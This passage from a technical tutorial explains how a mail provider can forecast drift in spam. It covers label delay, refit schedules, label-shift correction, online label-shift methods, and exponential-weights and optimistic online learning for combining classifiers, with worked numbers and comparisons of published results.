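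| Liu and colleagues | 28.5% / 28.0% / 27.9% | 47.6% / 47.6% / 44.8% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 30.6% / 29.4% / 33.7% | 57.2% / 52.7% / 59.3% |

Cai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained on the first four years of the headlines and tested on the last three. Cai and colleagues' LoTiC had an error of 28.4%, almost the same as Liu and colleagues' pooled classifier (28.5%) and slightly higher than their updated classifier (28.0%). This is probably because Cai and colleagues trained only small adapters for all their methods, including the baselines, while Liu and colleagues trained the whole model. The comparisons within each paper are therefore fair, but a provider able to fine-tune all of DistilBERT might gain as much from doing so as from the forecast.

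The differences are larger on paper titles, where the pooled error ranges from 47.6% to 57.2%. Some of this comes from different test years and amounts of data. For example, Cai and colleagues used a subset of 170,000 titles, and Madaan and colleagues averaged over many cut-offs. Even so, the range is several times the gain from LoTiC or TEA. Updating has a lower error than pooling by 4.5 points in one paper, a higher error by 2.8 points in another and the same error in the third, so a published ranking of the two baselines is a poor substitute for training both.

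Liu and colleagues also tested earlier forecasting methods developed by others, although they had their own method to promote. On seven data sets, DRAIN averaged 71.0% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for a classifier updated period by period. DRAIN was ahead by 1.1 points on satellite images and 0.3 points on rotated digits, but level or behind on the other five data sets. Gradient interpolation reached 96.4% on the portraits, compared with 88.5% for the pooled classifier, and also beat TEA there. It was less accurate than the pooled classifier on all the larger data sets.

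Computing limits explain some of these poor results. Liu and colleagues could apply DRAIN and gradient interpolation only to the last layer of their larger models, and they skipped part of the training for gradient interpolation. These limits didn't apply to LSSAE, but its accuracy on the satellite images was 48.7%, compared with 59.8% for pooling. On CLEAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 63.2% for pooling. LSSAE was already behind pooling by 13 and 24 points, respectively, in the first test period, so it was probably a weaker classifier from the start and didn't just lose accuracy as the data drifted. A backtest that also scores each method on held-out mail from month $c$ itself would reveal this kind of failure before any forecasting begins.

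## Using forecasts while data keep arriving

A provider that uses a forecast has to renew it every month, usually with labels that arrive late. Users take days or weeks to report spam, and staff may have to check the reports. By the time the provider knows how well the filter did in March, it may already need a filter for June.

### The monthly cycle

1. Before month $t$ begins, forecast it from all the labels that have arrived, and build the forecast classifier.
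2. Put the forecast classifier into use, and run the latest classifier silently beside it.
3. Classify each message on arrival, and store both classifiers' predictions.
4. When the labels for a month arrive, score the stored predictions.
5. Add the new labels to the training data, refit both classifiers, and return to step 1.

The provider needs the stored predictions because a refitted classifier has already trained on the mail in question. It also needs labels for a random sample of all mail, including blocked messages, because users can't report a good message they never received.

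Let $d$ be the label delay in periods, with $d = 0$ if the labels for month $t-1$ arrive before month $t$ begins. The newest labels at the start of month $t$ then come from month $t-1-d$, so the horizon is

$$t - (t - 1 - d) = d + 1$$

A two-month delay in labels therefore turns a one-month forecast into a three-month forecast. In the earlier example of a share that rises by 2 points a month, this delay raises the typical error from 5.3 to 10.0 points when the forecast extrapolates the share, and from 5.4 to 10.5 points when it repeats the last value. The backtest has to apply the same delay to its labels, or its scores will be too good.

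Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how label delay affects accuracy on streams of images. At each step, a network classified a new batch and then received the labels for the batch from $d$ steps earlier. On CLOC, a stream of photographs classified by location, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. About half of the drop came from the first ten steps, or 1,280 photographs. Some of that early drop may not be due to drift, because neighbouring items in a stream often have the same label, and a network can exploit this when labels arrive promptly.

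### How often to refit

If the provider refits every $r$ months, it classifies mail at horizons from $d+1$ to $d+r$. Suppose each extra month of horizon adds $g$ errors a month, and one refit costs as much as $c$ errors. The part of the monthly cost that depends on $r$ is

$$\frac{c}{r} + \frac{g\,(r-1)}{2}$$

which is lowest at $r = \sqrt{2c/g}$. If a refit costs as much as 450 errors and each month of staleness adds 100, the provider should refit every three months. It can estimate $g$ from the backtest. The delay doesn't appear in the formula, because we assumed that errors rise steadily with the horizon. If they rise faster and faster, a long delay makes frequent refits more valuable. Refitting more often than labels arrive achieves nothing.

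Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, give a method that retrains when it detects a substantial change in the class proportions, rather than on a fixed schedule. They prove that this preserves their error guarantee up to constant factors. Between refits, the provider can also keep the filter as it is and update only the forecast of the share of spam, since that update takes almost no computation.

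### Forecasting the share of spam

Suppose that spam made up 20%, 30% and 40% of the mail in the last three months. A straight line gives 50% for next month. If spam and good mail each look the same as before, the provider can correct the filter's scores for the new share without any retraining. Let $p$ be the probability of spam from a filter whose training data contained a share $\pi$ of spam, and let $\pi'$ be the forecast share. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability is

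$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

For a filter trained on the last month, $\pi = 0.4$. If it gives a message a score of 0.40, the numerator is $1.25 \times 0.40 = 0.50$ and the second term in the denominator is $0.833 \times 0.60 = 0.50$. The corrected score is therefore $0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50$.

The value of $\pi$ must be the share in the training data. If the filter had trained on all three months in equal amounts, $\pi$ would be 30%, and the same score of 0.40 would become 0.61. The scores also have to be good estimates of probabilities, which often means calibrating the filter on held-out mail first.

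The correction never changes the order of the messages, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Blocking at a corrected score of 0.50 is the same as blocking at 0.40 on the old scale. Under the stricter rule that blocks only above 0.91, the equivalent threshold on the old scale is 0.87.

A wrong forecast does limited harm here. If the share of spam stays at 40%, the provider that blocks at a corrected score of 0.50 wrongly blocks messages whose true probability of being spam is between 40% and 50%. Each of these adds at most 0.2 expected errors, since blocking a message that is 40% likely to be spam is wrong 60% of the time and delivering it is wrong 40% of the time.

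Extrapolating the straight line is riskier when labels arrive late. With labels two months late, the forecast is 70%, and the line reaches 100% six months after the last label. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds, as Krempl and colleagues do for densities, gives 75% and 93% instead. If the share varies with the seasons, the same month in earlier years may be a better guide than the recent trend. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of MRI scans, whose distribution changes between the skiing season and the rest of the year.

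The provider can also use the forecast share in training. Baby and colleagues weight every past example by the forecast share of its class divided by that class's share in the example's own period. If the forecast is 50% spam, spam from the month with 20% spam gets a weight of 2.5, and good mail from that month gets 0.625. This keeps all the old labels useful even though the proportions have changed. Another version continues training the existing network on batches with equal numbers from each class and corrects the scores afterwards. In tests on images, Baby and colleagues found it competitive with full retraining and 5 to 15 times faster.

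All of this fails if the content of spam changes. A new scam that resembles legitimate mail gets a low score, and correcting for the overall share of spam won't distinguish it from that mail.

### Estimating the share from the new mail

Online label-shift methods make the same assumption about the classes, but estimate the current share from unlabeled messages as they arrive. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a clinic that has to distinguish flu from hay fever. The proportions of the two illnesses change gradually with the season and outbreaks, and the model has to diagnose each patient on arrival.

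Their estimate generalises the earlier formula $\pi = (q - 0.01)/0.94$, for a filter that blocks 95% of spam and 1% of good mail. For a single message, $q$ is 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula gives a spam share of 105% or −1%. Neither share is possible, but the average over many messages is close to the true share. When half of the mail is spam, the standard error of that average is about 5.3 percentage points after 100 messages and 1.7 points after 1,000.

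Wu and colleagues compare several ways to combine these estimates. One averages the whole history, and another averages a window of recent inputs. A third, online gradient descent, slightly adjusts the correction after each input to reduce the estimated error.

The right window depends on how fast the proportions change. In one test, the stream switched between mostly dogs and mostly cats every 1,000 images. Averaging the last 100 estimates gave an error of 8.9%, and averaging the last 1,000 gave 11.2%. The best single correction for the whole stream gave 10.2%, and leaving the classifier uncorrected gave 11.6%. The long window did badly because most of its estimates still came from the dog phase after the stream had switched to cats. A forecast based on the length of the cycle could have switched at the right moment, but the comparison doesn't include one.

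Baby and colleagues let the method choose its own window, averaging over a long stretch when the proportions are stable and a short one when they move. They measure its regret, which is its total extra loss compared with a reference. Here the reference uses the true proportions at every step, which makes it a "dynamic" regret. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that in the worst case no method can keep the average dynamic regret shrinking towards zero, so any useful guarantee has to depend on how much the proportions change. If the changes add up to $V$ over $T$ steps, Baby and colleagues' regret grows roughly as

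$$T^{2/3}\,V^{1/3}$$

plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. When the first term dominates, drift that is eight times slower halves the average extra loss. They also prove that no method can do much better if it knows only that the total change is limited.

A regular pattern leaves more room for improvement. In a test on arXiv papers whose class proportions rose and fell in a sine wave, the error was 19% without correction, 14% with Baby and colleagues' method and 5.1% with the true proportions. A model that had learned the wave could in principle close some of the nine-point gap between the last two. Baby and colleagues point out that any time-series model can supply the proportions, but the method tested here uses averages. They report similar findings on sensor recordings of people's movement, where the proportions changed naturally.

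### A natural stream of 58,437 papers

Wu and colleagues also tested their methods on a stream with natural drift, the computer-science papers submitted to arXiv between 1991 and 2020. The task was to sort each paper into one of 23 categories from the words of its abstract. They put 233,748 papers in order of submission, trained a linear classifier on the first half, used the next quarter to calibrate it and estimate how often it made each kind of mistake, and tested it on the last quarter. The classifier received the test papers one at a time and never saw their labels.

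| Correction for class proportions | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.21% |
| Average of the last 100 estimates | 30.14% |
| Average of the last 1,000 | 26.09% |
| Average of the last 10,000 | 25.87% |
| Average of the whole history | 25.62% |
| Online gradient descent | 25.52% |
| Best fixed correction, chosen with the test labels | 25.56% |

Online gradient descent prevented about 990 errors. The shortest window, 100 papers, made the classifier worse than it was without correction, probably because the window holds only about four papers per category. The differences among the best three results are too small to matter.

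The best fixed correction achieved nearly the whole gain, so following changes within the test period added almost nothing beyond correcting for the change since the training period. Nobody could have known that correction in advance, but a forecast of the average proportions might have come close. The simplest forecast would reuse the proportions from the labelled quarter just before the test. Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this forecast or a classifier retrained on that quarter, so we can't tell how much of the gain required the unlabelled stream.

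### Weighting classifiers by their past errors

The provider doesn't have to choose permanently between the forecast classifier and the latest one. It can give each a weight that falls with every mistake. If $L_i$ is the number of errors that classifier $i$ has made so far, the exponential-weights rule sets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}$$

and picks a classifier at random with these probabilities for each message. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how quickly the weights respond. For 1,000 predictions and two classifiers, the best guaranteed result comes from $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln 2/1000} \approx 0.074$. If the forecast classifier has made 12 errors and the latest classifier 30, the forecast classifier then has a weight of 79%.

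To see what the rule guarantees, consider the sum $W = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$. It starts at 2 and never falls below the term for the better classifier, $e^{-\eta L_{\min}}$. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that each prediction changes $\ln W$ by at most $-\eta$ times the rule's expected error plus $\eta^2/8$. Adding up $T$ predictions and rearranging gives

$$\text{expected errors} - L_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln 2}{2}}$$

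for the best $\eta$. With $T = 1{,}000$ this is 18.6, so the provider makes at most about 19 more expected errors than the better of the two classifiers. The guarantee needs no assumption about how mail changes. Over 100,000 predictions, the limit is 186 errors, or 0.2% of the mail.

The rule assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. When labels arrive late, several copies of the rule can take turns predicting, so that each copy has its label before its next turn. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) describes a general version of this idea called BOLD, and *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) traces the first analysis of the delay problem to Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002. If labels arrive $D$ predictions late, using copies multiplies the regret limit by $\sqrt{D+1}$. With $D = 99$, the limit for 1,000 predictions rises from 19 errors to 186, which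 is too high to be useful.

A provider with monthly labels should treat each month as one round and use the classifiers' error rates as the losses. If these rates never differ by more than 5 points, the limit over twelve months is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.10$$

or an average of 0.85 percentage points a month. An extra month of label delay raises this to 1.2 points. These limits are large compared with many of the gains on natural data, so the weights protect against a very bad forecast better than they settle a close contest.

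### Optimistic online learning

Exponential weights use only past losses, although the provider may have a good idea of the next ones. In optimistic online learning, the learner acts as if its forecast of the next loss had already come true, then corrects itself once it sees the actual loss. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, developed methods of this kind. For the two classifiers, let $M_i$ be the forecast of classifier $i$'s loss in the next round. The weights become

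$$w_i \propto e^{-\eta (L_i + M_i)}$$

After the round, the provider adds the actual loss to $L_i$ and discards $M_i$, so a bad forecast doesn't remain in the total. Let $e_t$ be the larger of the two forecasts' errors in round $t$. With the best learning rate, Rakhlin and Sridharan's bound gives a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{2 \ln 2 \,\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2}$$

Over 1,000 rounds, this limit is 3.7 if every forecast of the losses is off by 0.1, 18.6 if every forecast is off by 0.5, and 37.2 if every forecast is off by 1. The last figure is the worst case and is twice the limit for ordinary exponential weights. The forecasts have to be off by less than 0.5 to give a lower limit than ordinary exponential weights.

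Individual mistakes are hard to forecast this accurately. If a filter has an error rate of 5%, a forecast of 0.05 for each message is off by 0.95 whenever the filter is wrong. Monthly error rates are easier to forecast. If the provider forecasts both classifiers' rates to within one percentage point for twelve months, the limit on total regret is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary rule above. It should base these forecasts on past errors at the same horizon, because scoring both classifiers on samples from the forecast distribution would favour the forecast classifier.

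The forecast $M$ can be any function of the past. Rakhlin and Sridharan's examples include the last loss, the average of all past losses, and the loss from the same phase of an earlier cycle, such as last January. They also show how to learn which forecast to use as data arrive. The method requires a learning rate suited to the total forecast error, which nobody knows in advance. *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) gives a rule that sets the rate from the errors so far.

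The same method can train the filter itself. For a logistic filter, each round uses the gradient of the loss, which determines how the weights should move, instead of the loss. The provider could calculate an expected gradient on forecast samples of next month's mail, update the weights with it, and later replace it with the gradient on the real mail.

*Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) extends optimistic learning to late feedback. If feedback is $D$ rounds late, the forecast has to cover $D + 1$ losses: the next one and the $D$ that have occurred but are still unknown. A label delay of $d$ periods gives a horizon of $d + 1$ for the same reason. Good forecasts can remove much of the penalty for delay, but with poor ones regret still grows at the usual rate of $\sqrt{(D+1)T}$. Each of the paper's algorithms learns from every observation, whereas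 separate copies that take turns each learn from only some of them. Flaspohler and colleagues tested the algorithms on forecasts of temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead, where a forecaster issues several forecasts before learning how the first one turned out and makes only 26 in a year. They report low regret compared with the best forecasting models.

### Handing over to the new mail

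Once month $t$ begins, the provider has unlabelled mail from the target period and can start ordinary adaptation. For the share of spam, it can combine the forecast $\pi_f$ with the estimate from new mail $\pi_n$, and give each a weight proportional to one over its squared standard error:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\pi_f/\sigma_f^2 + \pi_n/\sigma_n^2}{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_n^2}$$

If the forecast has a typical error of 5.3 points, the new mail should get a weight of 9% after 10 messages, 50% after 100 and 91% after 1,000. A large mail provider receives 1,000 messages in seconds, so its forecast of the share soon stops mattering. A clinic with 20 patients a day takes a week to reach 100, and antivirus software without a network connection may never collect enough files.

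Adapting to changes in the messages takes more data and doesn't always help. Botos and colleagues tried 12 methods that use new unlabelled images, including self-supervised training and test-time adaptation. With the same computing budget, none did better than simply training on the labels that arrived late.

Their own method did, by predicting a class for each new image, picking stored labelled images of that class with similar features, and training on those. Like DDG-DA, it chooses old examples that suit the current period, but it compares them with inputs that have already arrived. In some of the tests, it recovered all the accuracy lost to the delay. The predicted class determines which old examples the method can pick, so if the filter mistook a new scam for good mail, the method would train on more good mail.

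The provider can add the adapted classifier to the weighting as a third candidate. If labels arrive promptly, this raises the limit on extra errors over 1,000 predictions from 19 to 23.

### Signs that the forecast has failed

The earliest sign is a large gap between the forecast share and the share estimated from new mail. Suppose the forecast is 50% with a standard error of 5.3 points, and the first 1,000 messages give an estimate of 30% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap is 3.6 times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

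But the estimate may be wrong instead. Suppose spam does make up 50% of the mail, but spammers have found a way past the filter, which now catches only 80% of it. The filter blocks 40.5% of all mail, from which the formula estimates a spam share of 42%. The correction would then make the filter more lenient just as more spam is getting through. Estimating the error rate from unlabelled mail doesn't reveal the problem either, because it gives 2.7% when the actual rate is 10.5%.

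The provider can find out which is wrong by immediately labelling a small random sample. Among 100 messages, about 50 would be spam, and a catch rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish it from 95%. If the catch rate has fallen, the provider should stop correcting for the share and retrain on the new spam. Otherwise, the forecast of the share is probably wrong.

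Labels that arrive late provide a slower check. The provider should compare the forecast with the same method without extrapolation, and look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. If the forecast has been too high for several months in a row, the trend has probably slowed or reversed.

The exponential weights can be slow to react to a break in the trend. If the forecast classifier has made 100 fewer errors than the latest one by the time the trend ends, it must then make 100 more errors than the latest one before the weights are equal. Counting only the errors from the last few months shortens this lag, but the guarantee of at most 19 extra errors then no longer applies. After dropping the forecast, the provider can keep testing it and use it again if it beats the latest classifier for several months.
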